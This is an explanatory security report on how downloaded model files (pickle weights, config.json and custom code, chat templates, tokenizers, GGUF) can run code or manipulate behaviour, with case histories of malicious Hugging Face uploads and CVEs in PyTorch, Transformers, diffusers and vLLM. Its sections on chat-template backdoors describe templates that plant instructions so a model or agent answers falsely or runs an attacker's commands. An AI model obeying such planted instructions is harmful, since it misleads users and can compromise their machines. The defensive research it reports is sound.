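# Model files as an attack surface: weights, configuration, chat templates, tokenizers and model cards

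## What a downloaded model contains and what reads each file

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its trained numbers, called weights, so that other people can run it on their own machines. Most people get these models from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download them. Hugging Face is the largest. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion. The sale was still pending in November and should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

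A model from a hub is a bundle of files, and different programs read different parts of it. Some files hold only numbers. Others hold settings, text or small programs, and several of these can make the user's computer run code or change what the model does. The term "model artifact" covers any file that people distribute as part of a model, including the page that describes it.

### The files in a repository

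Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder with a public page and a history of changes. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models, expects the layout below.

The **weights** are by far the largest files. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. Developers save weights in one of several formats, and *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how much a loading program has to do for each. A safetensors file encodes only the weight values, so a loader needs very few kinds of operation to read it. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine. Those instructions can call functions, so a pickle file can run code while it loads. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as the safer choice. In March 2025, about 44.9% of the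 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, often next to a safetensors copy of the same model.

**config.json** is a short text file that describes the calculation the weights belong to, since the weights themselves are only long arrays of numbers. It gives the model family, the number of layers, the width of each layer and the vocabulary size. It can also point to Python files in the same repository.

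**tokenizer.json and tokenizer_config.json.** The tokenizer converts text into the numbers a language model computes on, and converts numbers back into text. It cuts text into pieces (a short word, part of a long one, a punctuation mark) and gives each piece a number, its token ID. tokenizer.json holds the vocabulary and the rules for cutting. tokenizer_config.json holds settings, such as which special tokens mark the start and end of a text. In Rocketknight1's *multi_template_test*, a small repository that a Hugging Face employee uploaded for testing, tokenizer.json is 3.56 megabytes and tokenizer_config.json is 475 bytes. A person can read a settings file that small in a few seconds, but checking a vocabulary of several megabytes takes a program and something to compare it with.

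The **chat template** is a small program, usually written in Jinja, that turns a conversation into the single long text a chat model receives. Markers in the text show where each speaker begins and ends, and the model continues from there. Templates can contain conditions and loops, which honest developers use, and a few lines can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the Qwen-3 template writes an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply when the caller switches off reasoning, so the model goes straight to its answer. QwQ's template opens a reasoning block at the start of every reply, which forces the model to reason each time.

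AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a guide to importing models into Amazon's Bedrock service, lists three places where the chat template can be stored: a file named chat_template.jinja, a file named chat_template.json, or a text value inside tokenizer_config.json. Someone who inspects only one can miss the template that the program will use.

**Python files.** Some repositories include their own code, usually because Transformers does not yet support the model's design. The library runs this code only if the user agrees, normally by setting the `trust_remote_code` option.

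The **model card** is the README.md file, which the hub displays as the model's page. It describes the model, its licence and its uses, and often gives the commands for loading it. Its main readers are people. Kellas and colleagues mention a popular model for recognising names in English text, with over a million downloads, whose documentation directs users to the flair library's loading function. This is ordinary practice, so the uploader of a model often chooses the program that will open it.

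### The same model as one GGUF file

People who run models on a laptop or a single graphics card mostly use GGUF, a format from August 2023 that puts nearly all of this into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a GGUF file into three sections. The header identifies the format and gives the number of entries to come. The metadata section is a table of names and values that holds what an ordinary repository keeps in config.json, the tokenizer files and the chat template. The third section is tensor data, which consists of the arrays of weights with their shapes and positions.

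A GGUF file does not include the model card, which remains a separate page on the hub. It also has no counterpart to custom Python files, because an engine such as llama.cpp, a widely used C++ program for running GGUF models, has built-in code for each model design it supports.

The change removes two of the easiest ways to run code on the user's machine, because the bundle contains no pickle and no Python files. But it also makes the template harder to inspect. In an ordinary repository, the template is a text file that anyone can open in a browser. Now it sits inside a binary file of several gigabytes, and a user needs a tool to extract it. The engine finds the template under a standard name in the metadata and uses it automatically.

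### From a question to an answer

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the official Transformers documentation, follows a harmless question to Zephyr-7B through the whole process. The system message, which sets the model's general conduct, is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate. The user then asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?"

Two function calls load the tokenizer and the model. AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained fetches the tokenizer files and the chat template from the hub, or from a local copy, and builds the tokenizer. AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained reads config.json, sets up an empty network of the right shape and fills it with the weights. The safetensors library reads weights stored in safetensors, while PyTorch, the underlying machine-learning framework, reads those stored in pickle. These calls open nearly every file in the repository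 before anyone prompts the model.

The program next passes the two messages, each labelled with a role (system or user), to a function named apply_chat_template. The function runs the template and gets back a single text, in which Zephyr's own markers separate the pirate instruction from the question. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it.

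Even models built from the same base can use different markers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do. A model performs far worse with the wrong markers, so the template has to be distributed with the model, and users have a good reason not to change it.

The tokenizer then encodes the text as a list of token IDs. In the documentation's example, the same function call does the rendering and the encoding, so the user may never see the rendered text unless they ask for it. The list goes to the function `generate`, which runs the network to predict a likely next token, adds it to the list and repeats, here for at most 128 new tokens. Finally, the tokenizer decodes the new IDs into Zephyr's answer, which says in pirate dialect that people cannot eat helicopters.

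The steps run in the same order for a GGUF file, but one program does them all. Llama.cpp, or an application built on it, opens the file, reads the metadata, loads the weights, renders the template, encodes the text, runs the network and decodes the output. The user sees only a chat window while this happens. Fogel and colleagues name three other inference engines that load the file and evaluate the template inside it: Ollama, vLLM and SGLang.

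### Two kinds of harm

A malicious file can do damage in two ways. In code execution, the file makes the host computer run an attacker's instructions. The attacker can then do whatever the loading program has permission to do, such as read passwords or install other software, and the model may still work normally. In behavioural manipulation, the file changes the model's input, output or actions without running foreign code on the host. The model might then give false answers or recommend an address the attacker chose.

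The table sets out where each can arise. Later sections take up the individual cases.

| Step | File | Program that reads it | Code execution | Behavioural manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | config.json and any Python files; GGUF metadata | Transformers; llama.cpp or another engine | Yes, if the settings lead to custom code and the loader runs it | Yes, through settings that alter the calculation |
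| Load the weights | safetensors, pickle or GGUF tensor data | safetensors library; PyTorch; the engine | Yes with pickle; otherwise only through a flaw in the loader | Yes, if someone has altered the weights |
| Render the template | Template file, tokenizer_config.json or GGUF metadata | Jinja renderer in Transformers or in the engine | Yes, if the renderer does not restrict what templates can reach | Yes, through text that the template adds or removes |
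| Encode the text | tokenizer.json or GGUF metadata | Tokenizer | Only through a flaw in the program | Yes, if altered entries give the model different token IDs |
| Run the model | No new file | PyTorch or the engine | Only through a flaw in the program | Yes; altered weights take effect here |
| Decode the output | tokenizer.json or GGUF metadata, as before | Tokenizer | Only through a flaw in the program | Yes, if altered entries change the words that come out |

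The table omits the model card because none of these steps uses it. The card can do harm only if a reader believes it and follows its instructions.

Code execution belongs mostly to the first two rows, so it tends to happen once, when the model is loaded. Manipulation happens while the model is answering, and an attacker can build a file so that it happens only for certain questions. A user who loads a new model on an isolated machine and watches for strange processes or network connections has a fair chance of detecting code execution but almost no chance of detecting manipulation.

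The two kinds of harm also need different remedies. The template shows this best because both can start there. In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a Python package built around llama.cpp, rendered templates with no restrictions, so a template could run commands on the host. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, prevents this. C++ engines are safer to begin with. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that they render templates in a restricted engine with no Python behind it, so the classic tricks for reaching the operating system fail. Neither protection stops a template that only adds a sentence to the conversation, because adding text is what templates are for. Fogel and colleagues point out that fully repairing the 2024 flaw leaves a system as exposed to this second kind of attack as before.

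Behavioural manipulation is harder to distinguish from code execution when the model is an agent, meaning it has tools such as a browser or a command line. If a template adds an instruction to run a command and the agent obeys, the attacker's command runs on the host. It still makes sense to class this as behavioural manipulation, because the file itself ran nothing and a sandbox around the template would not have stopped the attack. The severity depends on the agent's permissions.

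### An attacker who can only publish

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker with very limited capabilities, who takes a model that someone else made, changes part of the file and uploads the result to a public hub. The attacker has no access to the developer's training data, no control over the victim's computers and no contact with the victim afterwards.

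An attacker needs only an account on a hub to publish a model file. Other well-known attacks on language models require more access. Poisoning a model in training requires access to the training process, and changing the system prompt of a running service requires control of that service. Ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read later, requires some route to the model while it is in use. Fogel and colleagues also assume that the attacker changes only the template. That restriction suits their experiment, but a person who can upload a changed template can also upload changed weights, tokenizer files or Python code. An attacker who stole the original developer's account would be in an even stronger position, because the malicious file would appear under the developer's name.

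The victim in this threat model is a developer or organisation that downloads the file and assumes it is unmodified. This assumption is easy to make because, according to Fogel and colleagues, users generally take the template for a formatting layer, hubs treat it as inert configuration, and no independent check confirms that it matches the original. Any application built on the file inherits whatever is in it, so the consequences also reach people who never visited the hub.

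The attacker still has to get someone to choose the file. This is easier because people often download models from third parties instead of the original developers, whose files are too large for many users' hardware. Developers typically release the weights at full precision. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, the same model needs roughly 35 gigabytes, plus some overhead, and a 7-billion-weight model fits in about 4. Many developers leave this work to volunteers and small companies, who convert the weights, package them as GGUF and upload the result under their own names. A large share of the files people run come from these redistributors.

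Quantized files also rule out the simplest check a user could make. Anyone can verify an exact copy by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, with the original's. But a quantized file differs from the original in almost every byte by design, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering, and the user has to trust the redistributor for the weights, the tokenizer and the template together. The template is plain text, so a user can extract it and compare it with the developer's version. A difference may still be innocent, since organisations often customise templates for their own purposes. A redistributor can also pass on an altered template by repackaging someone else's file.

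Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. That is about ten files per repository, which is consistent with redistributors offering the same model at several levels of compression. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories across the whole site on 26 November 2026, too many for any team of people to read. Reviewing the templates is more manageable, because the 180,000 GGUF repositories contained only 3,130 distinct ones.

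## Weight files that run code when they are loaded

Pickle weight files give an attacker a more direct route to code execution than any other file in a model repository. The pickle format lets a file call functions as it loads, so the attacker's code can run when the user loads the model, even if the user's software has no flaws.

### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

A Python program keeps its data in objects. An object can be as simple as a number or a list, or it can belong to a type that a library defines, such as a neural network with its layers, weights and settings. To keep an object after the program ends, a developer has to save it as a sequence of bytes (serialization) and later rebuild an equivalent object from those bytes (deserialization).

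Safetensors can store plain data because it only has to hold weights. Pickle must handle almost any Python object, including types created after the format was designed, so it stores instructions for building the object. A small interpreter inside Python, called the pickle machine, runs these instructions in order.

The machine works with a stack, a pile of values that it can add to or remove from only at the top. Suppose the object is a table recording that a network has 24 layers. One instruction puts an empty table on the stack. The next two add the label "layers" and the number 24, and a fourth takes both off and stores them in the table. At the stop instruction, the machine returns the top item on the stack to the Python program as the finished object.

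Most instructions do only this. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three groups that do more. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name from the Python modules on the user's machine. Invocation instructions call it with inputs from the stack. Alteration instructions change an existing object, which may belong to the running program rather than the model.

Legitimate model files need these instructions too. PyTorch stores weights in its own array objects, so the file names the PyTorch function that builds them, and the pickle machine imports and calls it. But Python also includes functions that run operating-system commands, delete files and open network connections. The ordinary pickle machine will import and call those too, and whoever made the file chooses both the function and its inputs.

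After the attacker's code has run, the remaining instructions can still build a genuine model. The attack can also work if loading fails later, because the machine carries out each instruction as it reads it, without checking the rest of the file first. The security company ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless file that had an error after the instructions for writing a short text to disk. The file wrote the text before loading failed.

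Users can't always tell that a file contains pickle. PyTorch normally packs the pickle instructions into an archive with the raw numbers. Qin and colleagues list 13 extensions for files that may contain pickle.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011. In 2024, JFrog, a software company that scans new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day, published an early count of malicious models on the hub in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. It had found about 100 models with a working payload, the code that an attacker wants to run. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the findings, 95% were PyTorch models and about 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands.

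Far fewer than 100 of these were real attacks. JFrog had excluded false alarms, but it concluded that most of the payloads came from researchers and from bug-bounty hunters, who are rewarded for finding security flaws. They wanted to show that code would run, and one payload did this by opening the calculator on a Mac.

The model that JFrog examined most closely was a PyTorch file, uploaded by a new user, that opened a reverse shell to a real address. It had separate code for Windows and for other systems. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, so a researcher may have been behind this one as well. Soon after the model disappeared, more appeared with the same payload but different addresses. One had a warning in its model card not to download it, but users reported another from the same account as dangerous, which JFrog took as a sign that they had fallen victim to it. JFrog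 also connected a decoy computer with fake credentials to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection closed after a day.

It is equally unclear what the makers of the two "nullifAI" models intended. ReversingLabs (2025) coined the name and announced the discovery on 6 February of that year. Both models opened a reverse shell to a fixed address, and both had passed the hub's security scans. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, screenshots of the repositories suggest that the models had been online for more than eight months, and one had a name much like those in JFrog's report. ReversingLabs had reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved its scanner.

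Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer who analysed the files, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. The details support this view, since neither model imitated a popular one and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files as uploaded, so a victim would have had to unpack them first.

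A fake model from March 2026 was better disguised. Its config.json described a 24-layer language model from Qwen2, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Real weights for such a model take up hundreds of megabytes, but this weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. It contained only pickle instructions, which opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository went online on 27 March. Its discoverers, who describe the case in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), reported it to Hugging Face on 30 March, after 108 downloads. At that point, every scan on the model's page either showed "No issue" or was still waiting to run. Hugging Face then took the repository down.

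The number of victims may be lower than the 108 downloads, because some people download a model and never load it, and automated systems also fetch files from the hub. The discoverers reported no compromised machines. The uploader's organisation had the word "Testing" in its name, and its 12 changes to the repository in two days suggest someone was still working on the file. Still, the discoverers believed this was the first use outside research of a scanner-evasion method that academics had already published.

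Rapid7, another security company, found a case closer to ordinary crime, in which a suspicious Hugging Face account had uploaded PyTorch files that installed remote-access trojans, which give an attacker continuing control of a computer. So malicious pickle files have repeatedly appeared on Hugging Face, and some have stayed there for months, but these reports contain little evidence that loading one harmed anyone.

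### PyTorch's restricted loader

Loading most weight files requires only a few functions, so a loader can keep a list of permitted functions (an allowlist) and stop as soon as it reaches a reference to anything else. PyTorch has offered such a mode, called `weights_only`, since version 1.13 in November 2022. According to PyTorch's documentation, the loader in this mode runs only the functions and builds only the classes needed for a plain table of weight arrays and a few other basic types.

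For more than two years, users had to switch this mode on themselves. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, announced that it would become the default, first in the nightly test builds and then in version 2.6. The notice cited a ByteDance intern's attack on large computing clusters as an example of the danger. When it released version 2.6 in January 2025, PyTorch called the new default an important security improvement and warned that it would break compatibility with existing code.

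The fake Qwen2 file called a function that is not on the allowlist, so a current version of PyTorch with default settings should refuse to load it. People who had an older version or whose software switched the restriction off were most at risk.

The restricted mode has also had flaws, including two serious ones found by the security researcher Ji'an Zhou. The first, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run commands even with `weights_only` switched on. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a publication date of 18 April 2025 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. In the report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou noted that PyTorch's own documentation had described the mode as safe. The flaw therefore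 exposed careful users who had switched the mode on for protection. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, so the restricted mode never had this flaw while it was the default.

The 2026 flaw did affect the default loader. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 27 January 2026 and describes a malicious file that corrupts the program's memory and could then run an attacker's code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and explains that the loader failed to check some pickle instructions and the stated size of the stored data. Versions from 2.6 until the fix in 2.10.0 used this flawed restricted loader by default.

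Old versions also stay in use long after a fix. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, still listed its packages of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable in mid-2026 on its security tracker page, *CVE-2026-24747*. The restricted mode is still worth having, because exploiting memory corruption to run code takes far more skill than writing a pickle file that calls a function.

The mode probably fails more often because someone has turned it off. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that contained pickle models and no safer copy. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside PyTorch's allowlist. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the functions missing from the allowlist came from reputable libraries such as NumPy, which Python programmers use for numerical work.

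Some library developers, including flair's, switch the restriction off inside their own code so that their users' models keep loading. A user who follows the instructions on a flair model's card gets unrestricted loading without choosing it.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined how developers use models that a security database has flagged, for pickle or for other reasons. Of 16,977 such models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one open-source project. One sentiment classifier, flagged because of pickle, appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications. None of the recurring patterns the researchers found in the code around these models involved checking where a model came from or removing its unsafe parts. Developers often bypassed the security settings or relied on permissive defaults.

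A flag from a pickle scanner is weak evidence that a model is malicious. JFrog (2025) found that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning on Hugging Face were false alarms. The study by Nguyen and colleagues is therefore good evidence that developers are careless, but it can't show how many have loaded malware.

### PickleBall: a separate allowlist for each library

PyTorch's allowlist is too narrow for many libraries, but lengthening it to suit them all would give every malicious file more functions to call. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which instead creates a separate allowlist for each type of model.

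PickleBall uses the source code of the library that will load the model to determine what the file may import and call. The user names the class of object that the file should contain. PickleBall reads the definition of that class to find the object's parts, then reads the definitions of those parts, and continues until it finds nothing new. This produces a list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. Most of what a file imports only serves to describe the object, so the loader can permit the import and still forbid the call. PickleBall doesn't use the model file to make the lists, so an attacker can't influence them without tampering with the library.

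A modified pickle machine then enforces the lists while the model loads. It blocks calls to any function outside the shorter list. If the file tries to import something that is not on the longer list, the machine substitutes an empty placeholder and continues loading, and it raises a security error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Kellas and colleagues chose this design because reading source code cannot reveal every part of every object. Developers often attach extra records to a model after training, such as the paths of output files, and a user who only runs the model rarely needs them.

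The PickleBall paper tested the tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, two created for the paper and the rest taken from earlier studies of Hugging Face. Both PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted mode blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), and the restricted mode loaded 157 (62.3%). Preparing PickleBall's lists of allowed functions and classes took a median of 14 seconds per library, and PickleBall slowed loading by 2.6% on average.

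PickleBall's whole advantage came from four libraries whose models PyTorch's restricted mode could not load at all. For example, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. The researchers deliberately chose libraries that define their own object types, so 62.3% understates how well the restricted mode works on ordinary models, and the 15.4% from the larger sample is a better guide.

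The perfect score against malicious models is also less impressive than it looks, because all of those files called functions that don't belong in a model and that any sensible allowlist forbids. A more determined attacker might build an attack from permitted functions alone. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on model files but could not rule one out. Their tool also needs more work before library developers can run it unaided, since the researchers had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work properly. Users whose harmless models are among the 20% that fail to load will still be tempted to switch the protection off.

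### Why pickle persists

Safetensors avoids all of this, but pickle is still widely used. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The danger is smaller than that total suggests, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, and many of those users may never have opened the pickle file. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the site.

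In the latest count, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9% for March 2025, but they included popular repositories of any age, so the two figures don't show a decline. They suggest that most new models avoid pickle while many older pickle models remain in use. One of the new pickle models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors, but it counts models differently, so its figure isn't comparable with the other two.

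Pickle remains in use partly out of habit. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that PyTorch's own function for saving a model still uses pickle by default. Pickle is also more convenient because it can save a whole custom object in one step, while safetensors saves only the arrays and the developer has to store everything else separately. Developers who do convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software, as Meta did with Llama 3.1.

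Pickle can also return after the original developer has stopped using it. Many people fine-tune a published model (train it further for their own purpose) and upload the result. Llama 4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all originally released as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of them that included an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The user doesn't need that file to run the model, but it comes with the rest of the repository.

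Converting old files is also risky, because a program normally has to load a pickle model to convert it. Hugging Face runs a bot that converts models to safetensors and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer, a security startup, built a malicious PyTorch model that let its researchers impersonate this bot. An attacker could have used the model to propose altered files to other people's repositories under a name the owners trusted.

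### Other formats that can run code

Several other formats carry the same risk because they use pickle internally. JFrog lists NumPy files and the formats used by Joblib and Dill, two Python tools for saving objects. However, a NumPy file that holds only plain numbers does not need pickle.

Keras, a library for building neural networks and part of the TensorFlow framework, has a different weakness. A Keras file can store a network's structure as well as its weights, and the structure may include a Lambda layer, which runs Python code written by the model's author. Depending on how the author built the model, the code runs when the model is loaded or when it makes a prediction. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, issued an advisory about this flaw, CVE-2024-3660, in 2024.

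The risk depends on which program opens the file. JFrog explained in 2024 that the Transformers library loads only the weights from TensorFlow models and ignores the stored structure, so the Lambda code never runs, but the same file could run code if a user opened it with Keras. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript, another PyTorch format, among the formats that can run code when loaded. They note that TensorFlow's SavedModel format and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allow some operations that an attacker could abuse, though they knew of no real attack that used them.

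## Configuration files and custom code that run at load time

A repository can run code on the user's machine even if all its weights are in safetensors. It usually does so through config.json, the settings file that describes the network. The file holds only text and numbers, but some of these values determine which Python code the loading library runs.

### How a settings file leads to Python code

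The Transformers library has built-in code for many model designs. For these, config.json only needs to name the design and give its dimensions. The library looks up the matching class (Python code that defines a type of object) and passes it the numbers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers this secure because the file can supply only simple values and the library's developers have fixed the list of classes in advance.

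A new model design has no built-in class in Transformers, so its developer can put the class in a Python file in the repository and add an `auto_map` entry to config.json that points to it. Transformers then downloads the file and imports it. Importing a Python file runs the statements in it, so the uploader's code can run before the library has read any weights.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has a similar feature. As Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger*, Diffusers assembles a "pipeline" from several components, such as a tokenizer for the prompt and a network that turns numbers into pixels. The library includes many pipelines, but some models need a custom one, whose code the developer publishes in the model's repository.

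### What trust_remote_code promises

Hugging Face's libraries require the user's consent before they run custom code from a model repository. The setting `trust_remote_code` is off by default, and while it is off, the library should use only its own code. If a repository needs custom code, loading stops with an error. In diffusers, the error message names the Python file, links to the page where the user can read it, and explains which setting to change. The user is supposed to read the code before changing the setting.

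People turn the setting on because the model won't load without it. The error message includes the fix, and changing one setting is much quicker than reviewing a stranger's code. Unit 42 notes that the latest models often need new code as well as new weights, so people who want to try them soon after release have the most reason to turn it on. Once they do, nothing limits what the code can do.

The repository's owner can also change the code after a user has read it. Users can avoid running the changed code by pinning a revision, which means telling the library to fetch one exact version of the repository.

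Without a pinned revision, even a single load can mix versions. Transformers records the current version when it reads config.json, but Zaban and Shani found that some loading paths don't pass that version on and fetch the newest Python file instead. The owner of a trusted repository could briefly insert malicious code and then remove it, affecting only users who loaded the model in that interval. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file but runs the file anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

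### Transformers flaws that bypassed the setting

Companies write security policies around `trust_remote_code`, so a flaw that lets code run while the setting is off affects even users who follow them. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which the trade press reported in June 2026.

The flaw came from how Transformers read config.json. After handling a few known settings, it copied every remaining entry onto its internal configuration object, including private settings that only the library's own code was meant to change. One of these selects the code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others.

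Since March 2025, Transformers had been able to fetch fast attention code for graphics cards, called kernels, from the hub. From version 4.56.0, released that August, if the value of the private setting looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a kernel package from that repository and imported it without asking the user. One extra line in config.json could therefore make the library run code from a different repository, and the model would still load normally.

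The developers had made Transformers discard a configuration file's value for the public version of this setting, but not for the private version. A reviewer could also easily miss the extra line because it looked like a performance option.

The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, notes that Transformers does not install it by default but that it is common on machines that run models on graphics cards. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels, so most of the 232 million downloads were probably never exposed. Pluto Security argues, perhaps rightly, that the requirement concentrated the risk, because the machines with kernels installed are often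 production servers that hold cloud passwords and company data.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Transformers 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the first report. The library no longer accepts the private setting from a downloaded file. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection, so the attack should fail even if someone finds another way to name a kernel. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, which works only if developers foresee every dangerous setting.

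The release notes mentioned a security problem in one line among routine changes, and the CVE entry appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security blames the quiet announcement. It probably contributed, but old versions of PyTorch have also stayed in use after well-publicised flaws.

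Another Transformers flaw became public on 3 June. GCVE (2026), a database of software flaws, lists it as CVE-2026-5241. It affects the code that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between two images. That code replaced the user's choice for `trust_remote_code` with the value in the downloaded config.json, so the uploader could allow custom code to run without the user's consent.

### The diffusers flaws of July 2026

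Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran published flaws in diffusers on 27 July 2026, covered by three CVE entries and all with the same cause. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but a later step selected the code to run using different rules. If that step found custom code that the check had missed, the code ran without consent.

The simplest case, CVE-2026-44827, required nothing unusual from the user. When the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, the later step converted the empty value into a file name and looked for a file with that name, but the check did not. An uploader who included such a file could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model, while still giving them a working pipeline. The configuration file needed no changes, so the only sign of the attack was one oddly named Python file.

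CVE-2026-45804 arose because diffusers fetched and checked the configuration file, then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. If the owner changed the repository between the two requests, the user received files that diffusers had never checked. In the researchers' tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. An attacker would have struggled to target a particular user in that time, but the owner of a popular repository could make the change repeatedly and catch a small share of the people downloading it. Users who had pinned a revision or already had all the files on their machine were safe.

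A GitHub user named Vancir reported the remaining three variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In the first, the user loads a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another, and diffusers looked for the pipeline's code in the wrong repository's list of files. In the second, the user combines a model on their own disk with a pipeline from the hub. In the third, the user loads only a local copy that contains a custom component. Diffusers made no check in either local case because the check was part of the download function, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* explains. Users who downloaded a repository to inspect it before loading, which is otherwise a sensible habit, therefore missed the check.

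Version 0.38.0 fixed all of these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code. Hugging Face released it on 30 April, almost three months before Zafran published its findings, so anyone who kept the library up to date was already protected. Diffusers has about 7 million downloads a month, but Zaban and Shani reported no attacks that used the flaws.

### The same failure in vLLM

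Inference engines often use Transformers to read a model's configuration, and they must pass on the user's choice about whether to allow custom code each time they do. vLLM, which companies use to serve models to many people at once, failed to do this in three places.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448* covers the earliest case, from December 2025, in which the code for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models fetched and ran Python files from the hub even when the operator had explicitly refused. The next flaw was broader. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*, vLLM ran the code that `auto_map` pointed to without checking for consent. This happened during server startup, before any requests were handled, so an attacker only had to influence which model the server loaded and needed no access to the running service.

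Neither fix solved a third problem. In the files for a Nemotron model and for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, programmers had permanently set the consent to "yes" for loading certain components. Corgea's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* explains that the earlier fixes missed these lines because the lines were in a different part of the program. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) dates the public record to 26 March.

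These repeated failures suggest that checking consent separately in each loading path is a poor design, because every new model can add another path. The diffusers fix, which checks at the point where code is loaded, is easier to keep intact.

In every case below, code from a malicious repository could run without the user's consent. Where the last column gives an upper limit, that version contains the fix.

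| CVE number | Affected component | Further condition | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers: configuration and kernel loading | The user has installed the kernels package | From 4.56.0, before 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers: LightGlue loading | The repository contains a LightGlue model | 5.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers: custom pipelines | None | Before 0.38.0 |
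| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers: downloading | The repository changes during a first or forced download | Before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers: custom pipelines and components | The user loads a local copy or takes the pipeline from another repository | Before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM: a Nemotron configuration class | The configuration uses that class | Before 0.11.1 |
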